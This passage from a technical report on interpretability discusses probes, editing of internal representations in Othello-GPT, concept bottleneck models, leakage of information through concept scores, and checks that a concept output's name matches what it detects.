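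Othello-GPT is a small, eight-layer network of the type used for language models. It was trained only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "C5, D6". It was never given a board, the rules or the colours. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't have memorised the games, because a version trained without any games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

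Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Small non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, but about 26% of the time on the untrained network, so they weren't computing the board state by themselves.

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, the researchers edited that representation. They picked a square and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe indicated the other colour there, while leaving the rest of the board unchanged. They repeated this in each layer from the fourth onwards, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing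 and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 when the unedited predictions were scored against the same edited boards.

Another 1,000 edited boards could not be reached by legal play, so no game in the training data could have led to them. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board state that can be read from it, because the edit made the network predict a specific set of moves that followed from the rules and the new board.

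The researchers also edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of a particular move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that affected the probability were almost always those that made the move legal. For a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares also affected it, as one would expect if that network had learned something about good play.

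*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then explained why linear probes had failed. The network had encoded the board linearly, but in terms the first researchers hadn't thought of. It represented each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer, compared with 75.0% for black and white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and no weighted sum can express this combination.

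Editing also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation in each layer left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction could erase a disc, leaving 0.02 errors.

Even in this case, the board doesn't fully explain the moves. In the second half of the game, Othello-GPT often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in that half, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network seems to use the board alongside some shortcuts. These shortcuts may also help explain why Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike.

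*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the board layout, and they learned very similar features for it. This makes it unlikely that the encoding was a quirk of one network, though it adds less evidence that the networks use the encoding.

### Concepts stored more than once

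The edits to Othello-GPT had to cover several layers. When Li and colleagues changed a disc in only one layer, the next layer could change it back, because it also received information the edit hadn't changed. Someone who edited only one layer might have concluded that the network didn't use the board.

Removal tests can also miss a concept that the network uses if a layer stores it more than once. Suppose a layer has two copies of "wheel" and the task head takes whichever is larger. Deleting just one copy leaves the answer unchanged, even though the answer depends on wheels.

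*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found something similar in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Some latents in a sparse autoencoder were each active mainly when one particular name was the right answer. Deleting such a latent lowered the model's preference for that name by about 0.7, compared with an average margin of 3.73 over the wrong name. But with fifteen of them deleted at once, the model still chose correctly in 98% of the sentences. These latents accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the model could easily have represented the names elsewhere.

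The latents that responded most selectively to a name also tended to have less effect on the answer (*r* = −0.56). When Munigety changed the wording of the sentences, the latents' effects on the answer weakened considerably, even where they were still active for the right names. Latents picked for a concept output because they respond cleanly may therefore have little effect on the network's answers. Munigety thinks language models typically make only partial use of such latents, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model and one task.

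### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally looks for a rotation, so it assumes that concepts are linearly encoded. Some concepts may not be, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps from activations to concepts. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any limit on the map, the test becomes empty, because every algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof requires that:

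- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can;
- no two inputs produce the same activation in any layer;
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in order; and
- the network gives the right answers.

These conditions are fairly mild. If no two inputs share an activation, the activation identifies the input. An unlimited map can therefore recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and choose an activation that makes the network give that output. The map then performs the computation that the test was meant to find in the network.

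Sutter and colleagues showed that this can also happen in practice. They used a flexible but reversible neural network as the map and searched Pythia language models for the algorithm that identifies who gives something to whom. With this map, swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a smaller experiment, the network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were of the same kind (both equal or both unequal). When the map was a rotation, the comparisons seemed easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps. For one algorithm, swaps had the predicted effect only about 50% of the time with every map they tried, probably because even the flexible map was too small.

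Restricting the map to rotations avoids the problem, at least in these experiments. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, rotations came close to 100% only late in training, about when the model learned the task. But they see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. Linear maps are often defended on the grounds that they imitate what the next layer can extract, but Ivanova and colleagues argue that most steps between layers are non-linear, so a linear reader may underestimate what the network can use. A similar difficulty arises with "encoded", which means little until someone specifies the class of readers.

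The Othello result is less exposed to this objection, even in its original form, which used non-linear probes. Li and colleagues fitted their probes to board states and only then tested whether editing the represented board changed the network's moves. Distributed alignment search trains its map to produce the predicted change in the answer. A concept direction fitted only to labels that then passes a swap test is therefore better evidence than a map trained to pass that test. Running the alignment search on an untrained network takes little compute and can show that a map is too flexible.

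### Where a probe's score comes from

Researchers can also start from the probe and trace its score back through the network. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this with probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reproduces a layer's computation instead of its activation. This produces a network of sparse features with measurable connections, so researchers can calculate how much each feature contributed to a chosen number, such as the probe's score.

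Earlier studies usually used the next token's score as that number. Palit and colleagues also traced the probe's score and compared the two sets of features. The sets can differ because a model may register a concept without expressing it. For example, if a harassment report quotes an insult and then continues neutrally, the next word may well be "removed", even though the text contains something toxic.

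In Gemma, deleting the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation between probe features and next-token features was weaker for truthfulness. Deleting the probe-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the token in 25% of cases, while deleting the features that contributed to both lowered the score to 2.9 and changed the token in 67%. In Llama, deleting the probe-only features for truthfulness had almost no effect on the score.

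Palit and colleagues conclude that the machinery that encodes a concept is separate from the machinery that produces the output. This partly follows from how they chose the features, since deleting features that contribute little to the next token is unlikely to change it. Some of what the probe picks up does matter for the output, which counts against a complete separation. Deleting the features common to both sets reduced the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed the next token in 38% of cases.

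The experiment also measured effects only on the next token. A feature that didn't affect the word after the insult could still influence a later sentence, such as a refusal to repeat the insult. Even so, much of the toxicity score came from features that had no effect on the model's next-token prediction.

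## How can a concept output score well and still name the wrong thing?

Tests of whether a network uses a concept assume that the concept direction is named correctly. Suppose a "wheel" direction actually tracks roads. Pushing an activation along it may still raise the score for "ambulance", and the developer would wrongly conclude that the network uses wheels to recognize ambulances. The name comes from the labels of the examples, and a reader can match those labels without finding the network's own version of the concept. The reader may compute the concept from other information in the activation, or detect something that usually accompanies the concept.

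### Readers that learn the concept themselves

A language model's activations usually reveal which word it is processing. With enough training data, a flexible reader can therefore memorise each word's label and score well on parts of speech even if the model doesn't represent them. Hewitt and Liang measured how much a reader can memorise in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied ELMo, an early language model, and gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random. Each word kept its label in both the training and test sentences. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a reader that predicts them must have memorised them. Predicting the random labels is called a control task, and a reader's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

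| Reader of ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was almost as accurate on the random labels as on the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 hidden units more than tripled its selectivity and barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such readers, didn't help. The larger network also tended to label singular names as plural if they ended in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network picked up the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them itself.

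Selectivity also has problems. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it has only one label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task rather trivial, because memorisation is the best way to solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a reader whose accuracy on random labels was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the reader alone. I think it is right to, because a reader can only memorise a word's label if the activations identify the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a description of the labels can be, given the activations. A reader that has to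 memorise a lot then gets a worse score, and the researcher doesn't need to tune its size.

As a control, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained their ambition probe on shuffled labels but tested it on the real ones. Any reader would drop to about 50% in that test, however much it could memorise, so the result is little evidence of the reader's capacity. In the ELMo experiment, by contrast, memorising raised the test score because the random labels carried over to the test sentences.

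Another baseline keeps the reader and replaces the trained network with an untrained one. Layers with random weights scramble their input but lose little of it, so a reader can often still recover a concept. When Hewitt and Liang left ELMo's context-processing layers untrained and kept its trained word vectors, a linear reader still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for the second layer of the fully trained ELMo. Training those layers seems to have added almost nothing to accuracy, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the reader of the trained layer relied less on word identity. Training made a larger difference to accuracy on grammatical links between words, which was 79.9% for the untrained network and 84.5% and 89.7% for the two trained layers.

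### Concepts that occur together

Freiesleben gives a simple example of the other problem. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the examples, the "basketball" direction may represent orange. Neither baseline would necessarily reveal this, because the network may encode orange better after training than before, and a reader that relies on orange can't predict random labels. A representation with high selectivity may therefore encode only a property that goes with the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, is too generous in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the target property itself.

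Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, found this in networks trained to output concepts directly. When they erased the bill from a photograph of a bird, one network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It still predicted two of the three with high confidence when they erased the bird's head.

To control the correlation, they generated scenes containing two to four shapes from a set of six and varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together. They then tested the networks on scenes in which the shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. If each shape is present in half of the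 scenes, an "icosphere" output that only detects the torus is right 95% of the time on scenes with a correlation of 0.9.

When a torus and an icosphere always appeared together in training, accuracy on the uncorrelated scenes was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. Correlations could also lower accuracy for a concept outside the correlated pair. After training on scenes where cubes always came with a torus, accuracy for cylinders was only 77.2%. Training a separate network for each concept raised this by 21 points, so the low accuracy was probably caused by cubes and cylinders sharing features.

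A standard test set, with the same correlations as the training data, did not expose the faulty icosphere output. Heidemann and colleagues exposed it with three other measures: accuracy on scenes with only one of the two shapes, the response to deleting the shape, and a map of the pixels that most affected the output. But these checks can disagree. In a set of German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 often occurred together. Accuracy on signs with only one of the digits suggested that the "2" output was faulty, but erasing the 1 barely changed either output, while erasing the 2 changed both.

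Giving more weight to training scenes with only one of the shapes raised accuracy for the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at 0.94. It can't help when the correlation is perfect, because no scene then has only one of the shapes.

Linear readers trained on a frozen network have the same problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a linear reader to detect horses from the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. They collected 50 pictures without horses that it wrongly flagged, then trained a second reader to distinguish these from other pictures without horses. They did this for 148 concepts. The second readers, trained without any examples of their concept, detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the normal readers and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two kinds of reader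 had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the similarity between the directions for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a normal reader's accuracy is due to accidental correlations. Their experiment probably exaggerates how much. The first reader selected the examples for the second, so their directions were bound to be similar. A picture wrongly flagged as a horse may also show a donkey, which shares many of a horse's real features. But pictures of what the readers responded to support the general point. The "car" reader responded to roads and vegetation as well as cars, and "building" readers often relied on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky often appears there.

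A researcher who suspects a particular correlate can design a control task around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used readers to predict whether an activation copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a reader could have scored well by detecting only the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control readers on the shuffled labels. All 50 real readers outperformed their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position can't explain that difference, though some other correlate might.

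### The same network, explained with different pictures

The correlations depend on which pictures the developer has labels for. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, both parts of the Broden collection. They used network dissection to label 123 units with each dataset, and 60 of the units received very different labels. Unit 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

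Next, they fitted a direction for each of 32 concepts on ADE20k and another on Pascal. The directions were fairly accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, hardly more than unrelated directions would have.

They also explained the classifier's answers by the concepts labelled in each picture. The explanation for "hockey arena" was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when they used ADE20k, and plaything and road when they used Pascal. Dogs seemed important for "corn field" when they used Pascal, probably in part because 12.0% of the Pascal pictures contain a dog, compared with 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

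The low similarity between directions is weaker evidence than it seems, because many different directions can separate the same examples in a layer with hundreds of units. Two nearly perpendicular directions may therefore both detect the concept. A more direct test would apply the reader fitted on ADE20k to the Pascal pictures, and vice versa. The unit labels and scene explanations are stronger evidence, because their words changed even though the network was the same.

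Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts were harder to detect than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a scale that adjusts for how common each label is, the median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. One method explained "bathroom" using toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than "bathroom" itself. A network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first identifying a screen door it can barely detect, although many weak cues could together produce a reliable answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn and choosing labelled pictures similar to the network's training images.

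### Right answers from meaningless scores

A post-hoc bottleneck can still have these problems, even though it computes its answer only from the concept scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct answers don't guarantee that the scores mean anything.

Take the layer with two numbers, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and the task head that computes the ambulance score as 5*a*<sub>1</sub>. Now define two arbitrary scores and give them names:

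"wheel" = 0.6*a*<sub>1</sub> + 0.8*a*<sub>2</sub> and "flashing light" = 0.8*a*<sub>1</sub> − 0.6*a*<sub>2</sub>

The activation (1.2, 1) gives a wheel score of 1.52 and a flashing-light score of 0.36. A new final layer can compute 3 × "wheel" + 4 × "flashing light", which is 4.56 + 1.44 = 6, the original ambulance score. The *a*<sub>2</sub> terms cancel, so the two ambulance scores match for every picture. The concept names are made up, even though the explanation "three parts wheel, four parts flashing light" sounds sensible.

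The general argument is similar. Suppose the activations occupy only *m* dimensions of a larger space, so that *a* = *Uz*, where *z* has *m* numbers and the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1. A random matrix *P* turns each activation into *K* scores, *c* = *Pa* = *PUz*. If *K* is at least *m*, it is practically certain that nothing is lost, and the activation can be recovered as

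*a* = *U*(*PU*)<sup>+</sup>*c*

where (*PU*)<sup>+</sup> is the pseudoinverse, a matrix that undoes *PU*. The final layer *h*(*c*) = *g*(*U*(*PU*)<sup>+</sup>*c*) then gives the same answer as the original network.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat one, but a theorem about random projections covers this case too. The number of scores needed to preserve the distances between activations grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only with the logarithm of the number of units in the layer. So a few hundred meaningless scores might be enough for a layer with thousands of units.

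In experiments on four image collections, accuracy with random scores approached that of an unrestricted classifier as the number of scores grew. Bottlenecks with named concepts did only slightly better than those with the same number of random scores. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the scores represent the concepts they are named after, although these results don't prove that the named scores were meaningless. The final layer can use whatever information the scores carry, a problem related to leakage.

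### Shifted pictures

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore judge the concept scores directly. They call a concept reader "faithful" if it has the lowest possible expected error against the true concept labels on the task data. In this report's terms, such a reader is *accurate* on the task data. Their definition doesn't depend on how the network reaches its own answer.

The researchers tested readers on simple drawings in which every object has a shape, a colour and a texture, as in "red striped square". The task was to identify single objects from 36 possible combinations. They trained some readers on correctly labelled pictures of other kinds, and others on the task pictures with imperfect labels. For each set of readers, they trained a final layer on the concept scores and also tried the correct rule, under which an object that is red, striped and square is a red striped square.

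| What the readers learned from | Accuracy on those pictures and labels | True accuracy on the task pictures | Answers right, trained final layer | Answers right, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
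| Dissimilar pictures, such as abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% of labels random errors | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Readers trained on dissimilar pictures were 98% accurate on those pictures but 77% accurate on the task pictures. With a trained final layer, the answers were still 100% correct because that layer had adapted to the faulty scores. With the correct rule in place of that layer, only 21% of the answers were correct. A developer who checked only the 98% and the 100% would have missed the problem.

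Low concept accuracy wasn't always so harmful. Readers trained on pictures with several matching objects were right about only 70% of the concepts in the task pictures, but the correct rule still gave the right answer 99% of the time. The most likely explanation is that their thresholds were wrong for pictures with a single object, while the order of the scores was still right. These readers' directions were almost the same as those of readers trained on the task pictures (cosine similarity 0.97). A few labelled task pictures might have been enough to fix the thresholds.

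Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known bound to estimate the effect of shifted data:

error on the task data ≤ error on the labelled pictures + *d*/2 + Ω + λ

The term *d* measures how much the network's activations differ between the two sets of pictures. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell the sets apart from their activations, then computing *d* ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. Ω accounts for the limited number of examples, and λ is the lowest combined error a single reader can achieve on both sets. They treat λ as negligible if the concept means the same in both sets, but a shared meaning doesn't guarantee that one linear reader can detect the concept in both photographs and drawings.

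*d* is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it never makes a mistake. At 2, the bound allows an error of 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The estimate is more useful as a warning, and it needs no concept labels for the task data. In the drawings, it correlated above 0.9 with the actual difference in the readers' error between the two sets. In a comparison of just two collections, Broden and a set of bird photographs, the correlation was above 0.85. When the researchers combined these collections, they took the positive examples from one and the negative examples from the other. A reader could then have learned to recognise the collection instead of the bird's beak, so the comparison may overstate the harm done by a more ordinary shift.

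### Label errors that cancel and label errors that do not

In the row with random errors, the readers were much better than their labels. A quarter of the labels were wrong, but the readers were 98% accurate. Training a linear reader finds weights for which the errors, averaged over all examples, have no remaining connection with any unit. For a reader trained on labels *c̃*, this means that the average of (*p* − *c̃*)*a*<sub>j</sub> is zero for every unit *j*. The slope of the loss under the true labels *c* is then

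average of (*p* − *c*)*a*<sub>j</sub> = average of (*c̃* − *c*)*a*<sub>j</sub>

If the label errors *c̃* − *c* are unrelated to every unit, this slope is zero too. The loss has only one minimum value, so the reader is also the best possible for the true labels.

Randomly flipped yes-or-no labels don't strictly satisfy this condition, because a flip can only turn a yes into a no or a no into a yes, so the errors are related to the concept. But if the true probability of a concept is *p*, flipping 25% of the labels changes it to 0.25 + 0.5*p*. This is closer to 0.5, but it is above 0.5 exactly when *p* is. With enough examples, the output "present" or "absent" therefore stays the same.

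Systematic labelling errors don't cancel out. If an automatic labeller marks "boat" whenever an image contains water, its errors depend on a feature that the network encodes, so the reader will learn to report boats for empty lakes. Developers increasingly get labels from models that connect pictures with text, such as CLIP, and all three models in the table made systematic errors. These errors also correlated with the network's activations on the bird photographs.

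That correlation alone is a poor guide for choosing a labeller. Grounding DINO had the lowest, and so the best, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Its readers were also the most accurate, at 85%. Yet the correct rule worked for only 4% of its pictures, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. If most concepts are absent from most pictures, a reader that rarely detects any is usually right, but its scores are useless for identifying the object.

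The row with random errors also matters for interpreting the directions found by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The readers in that row were 98% accurate even though their average cosine similarity with the reference directions was 0.02, so a low similarity can't by itself show that a concept output has the wrong name.

### Checks for a careful user

A developer who wants to rely on the name of a concept output can test it in several ways:

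1. **Fit the same kind of reader to an untrained copy of the network and to the raw input**, such as pixels or word counts. If it does about as well there, its accuracy is not evidence that training produced the concept. For a flexible reader, a control task with random labels is also worthwhile.

2. **Test the output where the concept and its usual companions come apart.** An ordinary test set may contain too few wheels without roads and roads without wheels for a precise estimate, so the developer should look for more.

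3. **Edit the input.** The "wheel" score should fall when someone erases the wheels and stay roughly the same when someone erases the road.

4. **Label a sample of the data on which the output will run.** With 200 examples, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The developer should count missed cases and false alarms separately. If labels are unavailable, a classifier that easily distinguishes the new data from the labelled examples is a reason for caution.

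5. **Check automatic labels by hand**, and look for a pattern in the mistakes. Ten per cent of labels wrong at random may do little harm, but the same number of mistakes, all on pictures of water, can change what the output detects.

6. **Compare a bottleneck's answers with those from equally many random scores**, and try a final rule based on what the concepts mean. This is only possible when someone can write down such a rule, as with the drawings. For 200 species of bird, a field guide could supply one.

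The second and third checks work only for companions that someone has thought of. To look for others in an image network with a linear reader, the developer can map where the reader's score comes from. The score is a sum over units and positions, so the developer can add up the contributions at each position and lay them over the picture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues noticed in maps of this kind that the "building" readers relied on an upper corner, which their other visualisations had not shown. Readers that had to use the same weights at every position were much less prone to this particular mistake.

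## If a network is trained to output concepts, does its answer depend on them?

A probe can find only what ordinary training leaves in the activations. A developer who has concept labels before training can instead train the network to predict the concepts, which tends to make those predictions more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches on bird photographs with 112 yes-or-no concepts. Linear probes on an ordinary network got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, while networks trained on the concept labels got 3.1% to 3.4% wrong.

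The network's architecture determines whether its answer depends on the concepts it outputs. When an auxiliary head outputs the concepts, it and the task head take the same activation as input, so the task head does not use the concept outputs. In a concept bottleneck model, the task head receives only the concept scores.

### Auxiliary heads

With an auxiliary head π beside the task head *g*, training minimises

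*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub>(*g*(*a*), *y*) + λ *L*<sub>concept</sub>(π(*a*), *c*)

where *y* is the right answer, *c* the true concept labels and λ the weight of the concept loss. The concept loss changes the backbone and the concept head. It has no direct effect on the task head, whose weights don't appear in it. The task head can therefore still ignore the concept, as it ignored "wheel" in the layer with two numbers.

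The Go program KataGo has a head of this kind. Besides choosing a move and estimating who will win, the program predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. These ownership labels show where on the board a game was lost, which the result alone does not. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, reported that training it to predict ownership and the final score made it learn considerably faster. The backbone evidently benefits, but KataGo doesn't calculate its winning chances from the ownership map, so the two can disagree.

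Networks that drive cars often have auxiliary heads for the surrounding scene. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) uses the loss

*L* = *L*<sub>traj</sub> + *L*<sub>score</sub> + 2*L*<sub>map</sub> + *L*<sub>colli</sub>

The first two terms train the planning itself. The map term trains the network to predict whether each point on a proposed path is on the road and on the route, and the collision term trains it to predict whether the car would hit something at that point.

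In tests, such heads have had mixed effects on driving. *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding* (2023) reports that its network drove best in simulation with all four auxiliary scene tasks, though that version also received several frames of laser scans. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) kept its object-detection head and dropped the others, because they slowed the network and didn't demonstrably improve its driving in early tests.

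Better scene outputs can come with worse driving. In *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026), removing one component of the pretraining improved the map output and several forecasts of how other road users would move, but made the planned path less accurate and less safe. This shows that the quality of the displayed map is a poor guide to the quality of the plan, although the experiment changed pretraining and did not directly test auxiliary heads.

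Koh and colleagues also trained a bird classifier with an auxiliary concept loss. It misidentified 16.2% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, so learning the concepts seems to have helped a little. But if a user noticed that the network had the wing colour wrong, correcting that concept output would not change the predicted species, because the network computes nothing from that output.

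### Computing the answer from the concepts

Like a post-hoc bottleneck, a concept bottleneck model computes its answer as *h*(*ĉ*) from a list of concept scores *ĉ*. But Koh and colleagues didn't start from a frozen backbone. They trained the whole model for the task, and compared three ways of doing so:

- **Independent training** fits the concept predictor to the concept labels and separately fits *h* to the *true* labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
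- **Sequential training** fits the concept predictor first, freezes it, and then fits *h* to the predicted scores.
- **Joint training** fits both parts at once by minimising *L*<sub>task</sub>(*h*(*ĉ*), *y*) + λ *L*<sub>concept</sub>(*ĉ*, *c*).

The joint loss has the same form as the loss for an auxiliary head, but the task loss now reaches the backbone only through the concept scores.

Besides the birds, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays, which the model had to grade for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had labelled ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

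| Model | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Auxiliary concept loss | 0.425 | 16.2% |

So on x-rays the bottleneck cost nothing, and on birds it cost between 2 and 7 percentage points.

In return, a user can correct the concept scores, as in a post-hoc bottleneck. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on birds, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of concepts. The bird results are optimistic because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same concept labels, and the simulated expert never made a mistake.

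The independent bottleneck gained most from interventions, presumably because its final part was trained on true labels, which are what a user supplies. A joint model for x-rays with a low λ of 0.01 did slightly *worse* when its scores were replaced with the true values, so its final part had evidently learned to use those scores as something other than estimates of the true values.

Another experiment suggests that the bottleneck does change what the answer relies on. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training. For the test, they changed which place went with which species. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each misidentified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the training pictures for that concept covered many backgrounds.

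### How a score can say more than its name

In a bottleneck, the answer certainly depends on the number labelled "black wings". It may still depend on something other than black wings.

Suppose ravens and crows both have black wings and match on every other concept in the list. A jointly trained network could give every raven a score of 0.99 for "black wings" and every crow a score of 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both scores count as a yes, so the concept output is always right. But the final part of the network can also use the score to tell the species apart, which is called leakage.

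Training would produce this code because it lowers the total loss. The concept loss is −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 for a raven and −log 0.51 ≈ 0.67 for a crow, or 0.34 on average. Koh and colleagues weight the concept loss by λ = 0.01 for birds, so the code adds only about 0.003 to the total. Without the code, the network would have to guess between the two species, and its task loss would be log 2 ≈ 0.69.

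With a λ above 2, this code would raise the total loss. But scores of 0.99 and 0.999 could separate the species just as well with an average concept loss below 0.006, so leaking would still lower the total loss at a λ of 100.

The code also makes interventions unreliable. A user might see a black-wings score of 0.51 for a crow whose wings are plainly black and raise it to 0.99, which would change the answer to "raven".

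Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two kinds of leakage by mutual information. Leakage about the task is the extra information that a score carries about the answer, compared with the true label of the same concept:

CTL<sub>i</sub> = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*<sub>i</sub>; *y*) − *I*(*c*<sub>i</sub>; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

If ravens and crows are the only species and equally common, the uncertainty *H*(*y*) is one bit. The true label "black wings" carries no information about the species, but the score carries the whole bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

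Leakage between concepts is the extra information that two scores carry about each other:

ICL<sub>ij</sub> = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*<sub>i</sub>; *ĉ*<sub>j</sub>) / √(*H*(*ĉ*<sub>i</sub>)*H*(*ĉ*<sub>j</sub>)) − *I*(*c*<sub>i</sub>; *c*<sub>j</sub>) / √(*H*(*c*<sub>i</sub>)*H*(*c*<sub>j</sub>)))

This difference is above zero if, for example, the "black wings" score varies with the "long beak" score more than the two labels vary with each other. The subtraction matters because many concepts really occur together.

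### Evidence of leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) shrank the bottleneck to a single concept. A model given the true value of one x-ray concept predicted the arthritis grade with a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept score had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten. The single score must therefore have carried much more information about the grade than the concept it was named after did. Independent and sequential models had errors close to those of the model given the true value.

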